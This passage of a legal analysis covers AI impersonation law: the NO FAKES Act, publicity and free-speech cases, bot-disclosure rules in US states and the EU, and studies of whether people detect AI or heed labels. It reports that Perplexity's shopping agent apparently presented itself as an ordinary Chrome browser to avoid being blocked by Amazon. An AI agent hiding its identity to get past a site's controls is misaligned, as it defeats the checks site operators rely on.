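A claimant could instead recover actual losses plus the defendant's profits, if that came to more. The singer in Case A would probably do so, because her normal fee is likely to exceed $25,000. The fixed sums matter more for unknown people, as does a rule that makes a losing defendant pay the claimant's legal fees. A winning defendant would recover fees only if the claimant had sued in bad faith.

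If the bill had applied to Lovo's conduct, and the court had treated Lovo as an ordinary company, Lovo would have owed $250,000 in damages for ten videos containing a clone. That is slightly more than the assets it listed when it went bankrupt.

### Why a label would be no defense

Under the U.S. Senate bill, a defendant couldn't escape liability by announcing that a replica was unauthorized or that AI had generated it, though such announcements make trademark and passing-off claims difficult. In Case A, the headphone company would owe the singer damages even if the commercial opened with a clear disclaimer.

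A label could still help indirectly, as evidence that an exception applies. The bill exempts a replica that represents a person in a documentary or biographical work, but generally not if it creates the false impression that the person took part. A filmmaker who tells viewers that AI produced a dead politician's narration has a better chance of qualifying. The label wouldn't excuse a replica that no exception covers.

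### Where the bill stands

Lawmakers reintroduced the NO FAKES Act on May 20, 2026. It was the fourth version in about three years, after a discussion draft in 2023 and bills in 2024 and 2025, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18. Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, reports that this was a voice vote, so individual votes were not recorded.

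Despite the unanimity, Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, as Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) notes. In June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a lead sponsor, was negotiating with the White House to include the bill in a larger package that would override some state AI laws, according to a report carried by ArcaMax.

Cruz blocked the bill on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which cites Politico. One senator can stop a bill when its supporters try to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that avoids a full debate and vote. The objection doesn't defeat the bill, but Senate leaders would have to give it floor time for a full debate and vote. As of early December 2026, the bill is not known to have passed either chamber.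 If it doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

State law would still matter even if the bill passed. The bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as films and songs, but would leave in place statutes and common law that existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act would therefore survive, and so would California's replica laws, which took effect one day earlier. New York's December 2025 amendment is less certain to survive.

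### Denmark, Germany and China

Denmark's government proposed a comparable right in 2025 as an amendment to its Copyright Act, an odd place for it since a face isn't a creative work. The draft would let anyone object when somebody publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent. A separate rule would cover imitations of artists' performances, and protection would last 50 years after death. The draft covers sharing an imitation with the public, so it probably wouldn't reach the private call in Case C.

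The Danish government planned for the amendment to take effect on March 31, 2026. Published accounts differ on whether it is in force, so a claimant should check the official gazette, *Lovtidende*, before relying on the amendment.

Courts in Germany and China have reached similar results without a special statute by applying general personality rights. In August 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay €4,000, based on what a license would have cost, for using an AI imitation of a well-known dubbing actor's voice in two videos that promoted his online shop. In April 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded 250,000 yuan to a voice actor whose audiobook recordings had been used to create a text-to-speech product. A media company owned the copyright in the recordings and had supplied them to a software company, but the court held that this ownership didn't include a right to let others clone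 the voice. It protected the synthetic voice because listeners could still connect it with the actor. On fairly similar facts, Lehrman and Sage had to rely mainly on New York's publicity statute.

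## When is an AI imitation protected speech?

A ban on all realistic imitations would also ban a lot of legitimate speech. Comedians imitate politicians, biographical films put invented words in real people's mouths, and a news report about a deepfake usually has to show part of it. In the United States, the First Amendment protects most speech of this kind, so someone who proves every element of a publicity or digital-replica claim can still lose.

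### Fraud, lies and jokes

A statement doesn't lose protection just because the speaker knows it is false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a man had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, and the Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made such lies a crime. But under the lead opinion, the government may still punish lies told to obtain money or something else of value. Free speech therefore doesn't protect the caller in Case C, who uses a cloned voice to ask for bail money, or anyone who uses the fake bank chatbot in Case B to cheat customers.

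Mockery of public figures has strong protection too. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the preacher Jerry Falwell couldn't recover damages for his distress over a magazine's fake interview, in which he described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. The jury had found that nobody could reasonably take the interview as fact. A realistic clone of Falwell's voice reading the same script would be a harder case, because more people might believe it.

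Advertising has less protection than other speech, and misleading advertising has none. The company in Case A, which uses a famous singer's cloned voice to sell headphones, therefore has a weak free speech defense. The difficult cases are realistic imitations that fool some people but don't take anything from them.

### When is an imitation transformative?

California's courts balance publicity rights against free speech with a test from *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). An artist had sold T-shirts and prints of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The California Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects a work that adds something significant to a celebrity's likeness. A judge first considers whether the likeness is raw material for a new work or essentially the whole work. If that is unclear, the judge can also consider whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's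 fame. The artist lost because his drawing, though skillful, was a conventional portrait.

In *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013), a federal appeals court applied the same test to a video game under New Jersey law. The game included an avatar that matched Ryan Hart, a former college quarterback, down to his height, weight and jersey number. The court rejected the company's free-speech defense because the avatar played college football, as Hart had. Players could change the avatar's appearance, but that didn't change the outcome. AI companies may have the same difficulty if they argue that their users transform the likeness.

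The trial judge in the Reface case, about an app that swaps users' faces with celebrities', also rejected the transformative use defense at an early stage. According to Perkins Coie's *Reface/Off?* (2023), the judge compared the app to a Hallmark greeting card that put Paris Hilton's head on a cartoon waitress. The Ninth Circuit had declined to hold that the card was transformative as a matter of law, and Reface arguably changes less. Not every state uses this test; Missouri's highest court, for example, considers whether a use is mainly commercial or expressive.

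### Ginger Rogers and a dog toy

Trademark law has a different test for creative works. In *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989), Ginger Rogers sued over *Ginger and Fred*, a Federico Fellini film about two Italian dancers who had imitated her and Fred Astaire. The federal appeals court in New York held that the title was lawful if it had some artistic relevance to the film and did not explicitly mislead people about the film's source or content. Rogers lost, even though some people might have thought she was involved. Courts later applied the test to the contents of creative works as well as their titles.

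The Supreme Court narrowed the *Rogers* test in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a dispute over a dog toy called "Bad Spaniels" that looked like a whiskey bottle. The Court held that the test doesn't apply when a defendant uses a trademark as a brand for its own goods. A parody can still win under the ordinary confusion test, since people are less likely to think a company made a joke about itself. The Court didn't decide whether *Rogers* was right about other uses.

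Suppose someone makes a video in which a politician's cloned voice boasts about her own incompetence. The voice is an exact copy, which weighs against protection under *Comedy III*. But the California Supreme Court listed parody and social criticism among the ways to transform a likeness, and the new words make the video satire. California's section 3344 also exempts uses in news, public affairs and political campaigns. A trademark claim would probably fail too, because the voice is relevant to the joke, and the satirist neither claims that the politician made the video nor uses her voice as a brand.

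A new love song in a cloned singer's voice could get opposite results under the two tests. As in *Hart*, the copy does what the real person does for a living, and people listen mainly because it sounds like her, so the maker would probably lose the publicity defense. The maker would do better under *Rogers*, because the voice is relevant to the song and only an explicit falsehood would lose protection. But if the maker released the song under the singer's name, the name would work as a brand, and a court would probably apply the ordinary confusion test. The headphone commercial in Case A would fail both tests.

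### California's election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr. Reagan", posted a fake campaign video narrated by an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice, which called Harris "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labeled the video as parody, according to his lawyers' page on the case, *Kohls v. Bonta* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2024). *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (Spoto, 2025) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice this way "should be illegal". On September 17 Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes.

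The first law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block "materially deceptive" content likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from most liability for other people's content. He therefore didn't need to decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment.

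The second, AB 2839, applied to people who post or repost deepfakes. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, it covered content that someone knowingly distributed with malice in the 120 days before an election, and in some cases for 60 days afterwards. It applied only if the content would look authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the content could sue. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label that met the law's size requirements.

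Mendez ruled against AB 2839 on free-speech grounds in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). His reasoning had several steps:

- The law treated speech differently according to its content and viewpoint. A deepfake that hurt a candidate was illegal, while one that helped the candidate was not. It also had easier rules for some speakers, such as broadcasters.
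- It didn't fit the established exceptions for fraud and defamation. Fraud requires somebody to rely on the lie and suffer an injury, but AB 2839 required only that harm was likely.
- The law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, which means that it had to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that protecting elections is a compelling interest, and mentioned the 2024 robocalls in an imitation of President Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire.
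- California hadn't shown that less restrictive measures would fail. It could have covered only lies about when and how to vote, for example, or allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue.

The labeling requirement didn't make the law constitutional. Mendez found that the label would fill the whole screen in many videos, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also held that the law was too vague and violated California's constitution.

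His weakest point was his confidence in fact-checking. He relied on the challengers' expert, who described X's Community Notes and its chatbot Grok as scalable solutions. But a correction helps less when a fake appears the night before an election, and the state's expert had testified that political deepfakes spread too quickly to counteract. The law did have other defects, including that it would have let almost anyone sue a satirist, even people the video never harmed.

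The ruling does not affect most of the older claims over impersonation. Mendez relied on them when he listed privacy torts, copyright and defamation among the less restrictive ways to deal with deepfakes. A legislature could still ban an AI imitation of an official announcing the wrong polling date.

California appealed on September 19, 2025. Kohls's lawyers say the arguments in the appeal concern AB 2655 and that both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. No decision is known as of early December 2026. Kohls has also challenged a similar Minnesota law.

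### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

Most of the political ads made with AI that researchers found didn't disclose it. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), an academic tracking report, identified at least 164 such ads as of September 4. Of these, 69% had no AI disclaimer, and the undisclosed ads accounted for 78% of the spending. By mid-October the project had counted 220 ads, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). More than 70% of AI campaign videos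 carried no disclosure then, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

The true share without a disclaimer is probably higher, because the Wesleyan researchers found ads partly by searching for AI disclaimers and so were more likely to miss ads without them. The figures also include all ads made or enhanced with AI, not just those that imitate a real person.

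A political ad that doesn't disclose its use of AI isn't necessarily illegal. No federal law requires a disclaimer. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) reports that more than 30 states had some law on AI in political advertising by June 2026, but the rules vary. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, link the lack of disclosure to this patchwork. Enforcement is only beginning. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon was investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who had lost a Republican primary for Congress, in a test of the state's two-year-old disclosure law.

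Some of the ads show how hard it is to separate satire from deception. In January Senator John Cornyn posted an AI video that depicted Wesley Hunt, a rival in the Texas Republican primary, as a "show dog", without disclosing that it was fake (The Texas Tribune (2026)). The video is an insult that few voters would take for a factual claim. A group called Citizens for Sanity went further in ads that PolitiFact examined, which showed a lifelike James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate, seeming to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

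If Talarico sued for defamation, he could easily show that the group knew he had never said this, since it invented the scene. The parties would dispute whether reasonable viewers thought the scene was real. In the ad, a woman hurries three children past him and warns them not to make eye contact, which suggests a comedy sketch. But some people will have seen only a few seconds of it on a phone.

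### Would the NO FAKES Act remove lawful satire?

The same problem is behind the dispute over the NO FAKES Act. Senator Ted Cruz, who blocked the bill in September, and the free-speech group FIRE fear that it would lead platforms to take down lawful satire. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Trendacosta (2026) calls the bill "another layer of internet censorship" in *Tell Congress*. Its lead sponsors, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Chris Coons, point to the bill's exceptions for protected speech. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Blackburn's office, adds that the new counter-notice procedure, which lets uploaders object to a removal, would better protect free speech.

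The U.S. Senate bill's wording mostly supports its sponsors on who would win in court. It excludes replicas used in news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, and it allows some fictionalization in biographical works. Kohls's video would probably qualify, and the bill wouldn't require him to label it. But the satire must be "bona fide", and a politician's lawyer could dispute what that means.

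The critics have a better case that the bill would lead platforms to remove lawful parodies. A platform that removed a parody after a notice would owe nothing under the bill. If it left the parody up and a court later decided that the satire exception didn't apply, it would usually owe at least the bill's fixed damages. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual losses if the platform reasonably believed that something wasn't a digital replica, but not if it reasonably believed that a replica was satire. Most platforms would probably remove a parody before working out whether the exception applied. The penalty for dishonest notices would deter some politicians, but not those who sincerely think a parody of them is unlawful.

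A platform that receives a counter-notice doesn't have to restore the video. Copyright law has a similar system, but it gives platforms a reason to restore material, because doing so protects them if the uploader sues. The bill's 14-day wait also means that a satirist whose video was removed ten days before an election couldn't get it back through this procedure before the vote.

The rule that platforms must remove later uploads of the same file could also block lawful uses, because the exceptions depend on how someone uses a replica, while a digital fingerprint identifies only the file. If a journalist reposted an unlawful deepfake to expose it, the platform might remove that post automatically. The Senate could fix much of this by requiring platforms to restore material after an unanswered counter-notice and by protecting them when they reasonably treat something as satire or news.

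Even if the bill passed, it wouldn't settle the argument in Kohls's case, because it would leave state laws on election-related replicas in place.

### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Kohls used AI to make his video, but the satire was his own, just as a photograph is the photographer's work. When a chatbot generates the words, it is less clear whose speech they are.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major ruling on whether an AI imitation is protected speech. A 14-year-old boy in Florida had died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued the developer, which argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. She replied that speech requires a human who intends to communicate something. As the National Constitution Center recounts, she relied on an old case in which an appeals court doubted that Blackie,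 a talking cat, had free-speech rights, a comparison the company called "misplaced".

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage" (WUFT, 2025). But she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the output. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that she also allowed claims that treated the chatbot as a defective product, though she didn't decide that it was one. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling.

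FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls Conway's free-speech analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. Its criticism of the reasoning is fair, but Conway only declined to decide the question on an early motion. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls the decision a "punt". The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts the decision with a Georgia state court ruling that suggested a chatbot's output could be expressive speech.

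The answer matters most for new laws about what chatbots may say. If the output isn't speech, a state ban on chatbots posing as real people wouldn't have to pass strict scrutiny. If it is speech, or if users have a right to receive it, a broad ban could fail for the same reasons as AB 2839. The fake bank in Case B would lose either way, because the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud even when a human commits it.

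## When must a machine say that it is one, and does disclosure work?

In the European Union, nearly every AI system that talks to people must now let them know that it isn't human. The United States has no general federal rule, so the duty depends on the state, the machine's purpose and sometimes whether anyone asks. These bot-disclosure laws address machines that pass as human, but do far less about machines that impersonate a particular person or company.

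| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must disclose | Main exceptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California BOT Act (2019) | Using a bot to deceive someone online for a sale or a vote | Whoever uses the bot | Platforms that only host it | Up to $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair-competition law |
| Utah (2024, amended 2025) | A consumer's clear question, or a high-risk interaction in a licensed profession | The business or professional | Clear notice from the start and throughout | Up to $2,500 per violation |
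| Maine (2025) | A chatbot in trade that may mislead a reasonable consumer | The business that uses it | None | Up to $10,000 per intentional violation |
| California SB 243 (2026) | A companion chatbot that would mislead a reasonable person | Its operator | Customer-service bots, some game characters and voice assistants | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| New York synthetic performers (2026) | An advertisement with an invented AI performer | The advertisement's producer, if it knows | Audio advertisements, most advertisements for films and games, translation | $1,000, then $5,000 |
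| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Direct interaction with a person | The developer | Obvious cases, authorized crime-fighting | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | A deepfake, or published AI text on a matter of public interest | The deployer | Personal use, text that a human editor has reviewed | The same |

### What the American laws leave out

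California's BOT Act (SB 1001) is the narrowest of these laws. Under *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it applies only to someone who uses a bot online intending to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. The user must also intend to deceive that person about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, which Steptoe's *No Bots About It* calls a safe harbour.

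The requirement of a second deception is easy to overlook, and it excuses many undisclosed bots. Suppose a headphone shop has a chatbot called Katie, with a smiling photograph and accurate answers about battery life. The shop may want customers to think Katie is human, but it isn't deceiving them about the headphones, so on the Act's plain wording it has probably not broken the law. Schwartz (2019), in an early commentary for lawyers, pointed to the Act's "significant limitations" and noted that public-service bots were largely unaffected. A bill to amend the Act, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee on August 29, 2025.

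Maine's law applies regardless of intent if a chatbot might lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human, so Katie would need a label there. Utah's law mostly requires disclosure only when the consumer asks. A licensed professional must disclose AI use without being asked only in high-risk interactions, for example when an AI system collects someone's health or financial details and gives advice that the person might rely on for an important decision.

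Recent state laws focus on companion chatbots, which are designed to keep up a relationship with the user. California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors at least every three hours that the companion isn't human. Since November 2025, New York has required notices at the start of a conversation and every three hours, even if no reasonable person would be fooled. Washington's HB 2225, signed in March 2026, has a similar rule with hourly reminders for minors and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

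These companion laws address emotional dependence more than impersonation. The reminders repeat because someone can know that a companion is software and still rely on it too much. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover Katie or the fake bank chatbot in Case B.

### What now applies in the European Union

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some duties for high-risk systems. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the transparency duties in Article 50 still took effect on August 2, 2026, with their substance unchanged. The amendment delayed only one of these duties, adding machine-readable marks to AI output, and only for systems already on the market. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus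 final green light* (2026) gives December 2, 2026 as the deadline for those systems, so that extension has also ended.

Article 50(1) requires developers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant". One prominent notice will usually do, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice. The system must also disclose what it is when someone asks or seems confused.

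Disclosure isn't required if the interaction is obviously artificial. The guidelines limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt", such as a coding assistant that only professional programmers can use. A helpdesk chatbot for the general public doesn't qualify. The Commission reasons that people can know chatbots exist and still not recognize one.

Article 50(4) applies to deployers and covers deepfakes and some published text. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing persons, places, events or certain other things and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission says in its guidelines that "existing" includes people and things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented influencer would need a label. This reading stretches the word but suits the law's purpose. The guidelines aren't binding, and only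 the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning.

In Case A, where a company uses a famous singer's cloned voice to sell headphones, Article 50(4) would require an audible label. This would apply even to an advertiser in California if it used AI to make the advertisement and intended it to run in the EU. But a company that hires an advertising agency and takes no part in deciding how the agency uses AI isn't a deployer, so the agency would have to add the label.

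The rule has some large gaps:

- Personal use. An individual who posts a deepfake on social media in a purely personal capacity doesn't have to label it. A student who clones a teacher's voice as a joke would therefore owe no label, however cruel the joke was.
- Private answers. The rule on text covers only what someone publishes. A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it doesn't count, so the invented articles in the publishers' case against Cohere would probably need no label under Article 50(4).
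- Art and satire. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical still need a disclosure, but it can be one that doesn't spoil the work. This is gentler than the labeling rule in the California election law that Judge Mendez struck down.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce these duties, and anyone can complain to an authority. Article 50 itself doesn't entitle the person imitated to damages. No fines under it are known as of early December 2026.

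### New York's rule on invented performers

Since June 9, 2026, New York has required a conspicuous disclosure in advertisements that contain a "synthetic performer", which the law defines as one who isn't recognizable as any identifiable real performer. The requirement covers an AI-generated family in a furniture commercial, for example, but not an imitation of a recognizable person, such as the singer in Case A. The state's publicity law governs those imitations instead.

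A second reason the law wouldn't apply to the headphone commercial is that it exempts audio advertisements. A radio commercial in New York can therefore use an invented AI voice without disclosing it. This exemption is odd if the aim is to prevent deception, since listeners have even fewer clues than viewers that a performer is artificial.

### A true label on a false identity

If the fake bank chatbot in Case B opened every conversation with "I'm an AI system", that would satisfy Maine's law and give its operator a complete defense under California's BOT Act. The disclosure might even help the fraud by making the chatbot's false claim to represent the bank more believable, since customers expect a real bank's chatbot to disclose that it is an AI.

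The European Commission comes closest to closing this gap. In its guidelines, it expects AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or purchases, to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. An agent that falsely named the bank would fail the second requirement. But Article 50(1) itself mentions only the first, so a court might not accept the second. The definition of a provider, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also refers to someone who puts a system into service "under its own name or trademark", whereas the fraudster uses somebody else's. A court would probably not let the fraudster benefit from that wording, but disclosure law is an indirect way to deal with a false claim to represent the bank.

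A label also doesn't give anyone permission to use a voice. Under the EU guidelines, a deployer who depicts a real person must still comply with the laws that protect that person's image and voice. If the headphone commercial opened with "this voice is AI-generated", the company would comply with Article 50(4), but the singer could still sue under German personality law or section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law.

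Disclosure laws don't help in Case C, where a caller uses a clone of someone's voice to beg that person's relatives for money. The caller may be a human using voice-conversion software, so there may be no bot to disclose. Article 50(4) could apply if the caller makes a living from such calls, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. But a caller who is trying to steal a family's savings won't disclose that the voice is fake.

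### Software that shops like a human

Some AI agents act on websites as if they were human visitors. The main dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things on the customer's instructions. A browser normally identifies itself to a website with a short line of text called a user-agent string. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify the assistant and block it. Amazon says Perplexity disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

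This differs from the three cases because the agent has the customer's permission. Amazon correctly identifies the customer and is mistaken only about whether the customer or the agent is clicking.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. A trial judge granted an injunction on March 9, 2026, finding that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission and that the customers' permission wasn't enough. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the appeals court reversed that order on August 4. The judges held that Amazon would probably lose because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reasons, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026)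 on Eric Goldman's blog.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court. Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). This could matter a great deal because the judges limited their ruling to the facts then before them, as Retail Insight Network notes. No later ruling is known as of early December 2026.

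The decision holds only that Amazon probably can't use these anti-hacking laws against Perplexity on those facts. It leaves open claims such as breach of contract, and it doesn't give agents a right to hide what they are. Bot-disclosure laws wouldn't help Amazon much either. California's BOT Act protects any "person", which includes companies, according to a California Assembly committee summary, but an agent that orders and pays for a kettle hasn't deceived Amazon about the content of the order. In the EU, the Commission excludes exchanges between machines that never reach a human from the disclosure duty. If the agent wrote to a human seller about a late parcel, it would have to disclose that it is a machine.

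There is a reasonable case for making shopping agents identify themselves, since a shop may need to trace errors and prevent fraud. But a shop can also use this information to block competitors, and Amazon has its own AI shopping assistant. A disclosure rule would work better if it also limited the reasons a dominant shop could block agents.

### Can people tell without a label?

Disclosure laws assume that people can't reliably spot a machine for themselves, and the evidence supports this for short text conversations. In Jones and Bergen's (2024) *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, participants chatted for five minutes with either a human or a machine and then decided which it was. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and humans to be human 67% of the time.

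The same researchers, Jones and Bergen, then made the test harder for the machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), each judge exchanged messages with a human and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes and had to pick the human. The 284 participants were undergraduates and paid online workers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act like an introverted young person who uses slang, judges picked it over the real human 73% of the time. That fell to 36% when it had only a basic instruction to seem human. Judges picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

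The experiment is strong evidence that a company could build a chatbot that most people would take for human in a short conversation. It doesn't measure what share of customers are confused now. Judges in the experiment were looking for a machine and had a human to compare it with, which should make detection easier than in an ordinary chat. On the other hand, bank customers may already expect a chatbot, and one that writes like a slangy teenager isn't plausible as a bank clerk. A trademark survey would have to use the actual chatbot and website.

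The experiment also casts doubt on Utah's approach. Judges asked directly whether their partner was human in only 19% of games, even though their task was to find out. Customers with a billing problem have less reason to ask, so a duty to disclose only when asked will miss most of them.

Cloned voices are hard to detect. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, played listeners recordings of real speakers and AI copies. When listeners heard a real voice and its clone, they thought both came from the same person about 80% of the time. In a separate task, they correctly identified an AI voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

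The first result matters more for impersonation. It would help the singer in Case A prove that the clone sounds like her, but not that listeners think she approved of the headphones. Unlike the participants, the relatives in Case C know the voice well, which might help them notice a fake. But they are also frightened and listening over a phone line, and no experiment with strangers' voices can show whether these conditions matter more than knowing the voice.

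### Do labels change what people believe or do?

Labeling a message as AI-written often has little effect on how much it influences people, even when they believe the label. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani, Shi and colleagues, 2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds.

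Labels seem to work better on images used to make false claims. In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) tested several labels on misleading AI images with 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the claims, but labels that only identified the images as AI-generated did little to change whether people said they would engage with the posts.

These two findings are compatible. An argument about tax policy can be just as good if a machine wrote it, so a sensible reader might ignore the label. A picture is evidence that something happened, and it loses most of that value when viewers learn it is synthetic. A cloned endorsement is more like the picture, because its force depends on the celebrity having said the words.

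A deepfake can influence viewers even after they have been warned about it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the video to judge the person's guilt, including some who had received a specific warning and believed it. This suggests that a label does not fully remove the harm to the person imitated.

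In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company who received sales calls about loans. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as skilled human staff. When the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers hung up sooner and rated it as less knowledgeable, although its sales pitch was the same.

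That study shows that buyers can care a great deal about whether they are dealing with a machine, which is a good reason to require disclosure. It also shows why honest businesses might resist. If disclosure were voluntary, the sellers who disclosed would be at a disadvantage, so a legal duty on all sellers is fairer. The effect may well be smaller now that people talk to AI every day.

None of these studies tested the question that matters most in Case A, which is whether listeners think the singer approved the advertisement. An experiment could play the headphone commercial with no label, with "AI-generated voice", and with "the singer had no part in this advertisement", and then ask listeners that question. The "AI-generated voice" label could easily work no better than no label, since stars do license their voices. Until someone runs that experiment, courts should be wary of accepting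 a bare AI label as proof that listeners weren't confused.

### Does compelled disclosure violate free speech?

In the United States, a law that compels speech can violate the First Amendment, as a ban on speech can. Lamo and Calo (2019) made the best-known case against broad bot-disclosure laws in *Regulating Bot Speech*. They worried more about enforcement than about the label. If the authorities suspect that an anonymous account is a bot, the human who runs it may have to identify themselves to prove otherwise, losing the anonymity that the First Amendment protects.

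In the 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, participants mistook real humans for machines about a third of the time. A government could also try to silence a critic by accusing them of being a bot. Lamo and Calo add that some bots are works of art or satire that depend on the audience not knowing they are bots, and they prefer narrow laws aimed at particular harms.

The usual reply is that courts have long allowed governments to require disclosures in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. "This is an automated system" is factual and brief, so Maine's law, Utah's law and New York's rule on synthetic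 performers should be fairly safe under *Zauderer*.

The commercial half of California's BOT Act should survive a First Amendment challenge too, because it applies only to people who are trying to deceive buyers. The half about votes is more vulnerable because political speech isn't commercial, so a court would probably apply a stricter test, as Judge Mendez did to the state's law on election deepfakes. The Act's requirement of intent to deceive would help California defend it. No court is known to have ruled on the Act's constitutionality.

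Companion chatbots are harder to classify. The company sells a product, but the conversation isn't an advertisement, and the courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. A notice at the start is a small burden, but an adult who pays for an immersive story might fairly object to an interruption every three hours, particularly if they never doubted that the chatbot was a machine. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court rejected a required notice partly because it could drown out the speaker's own message.

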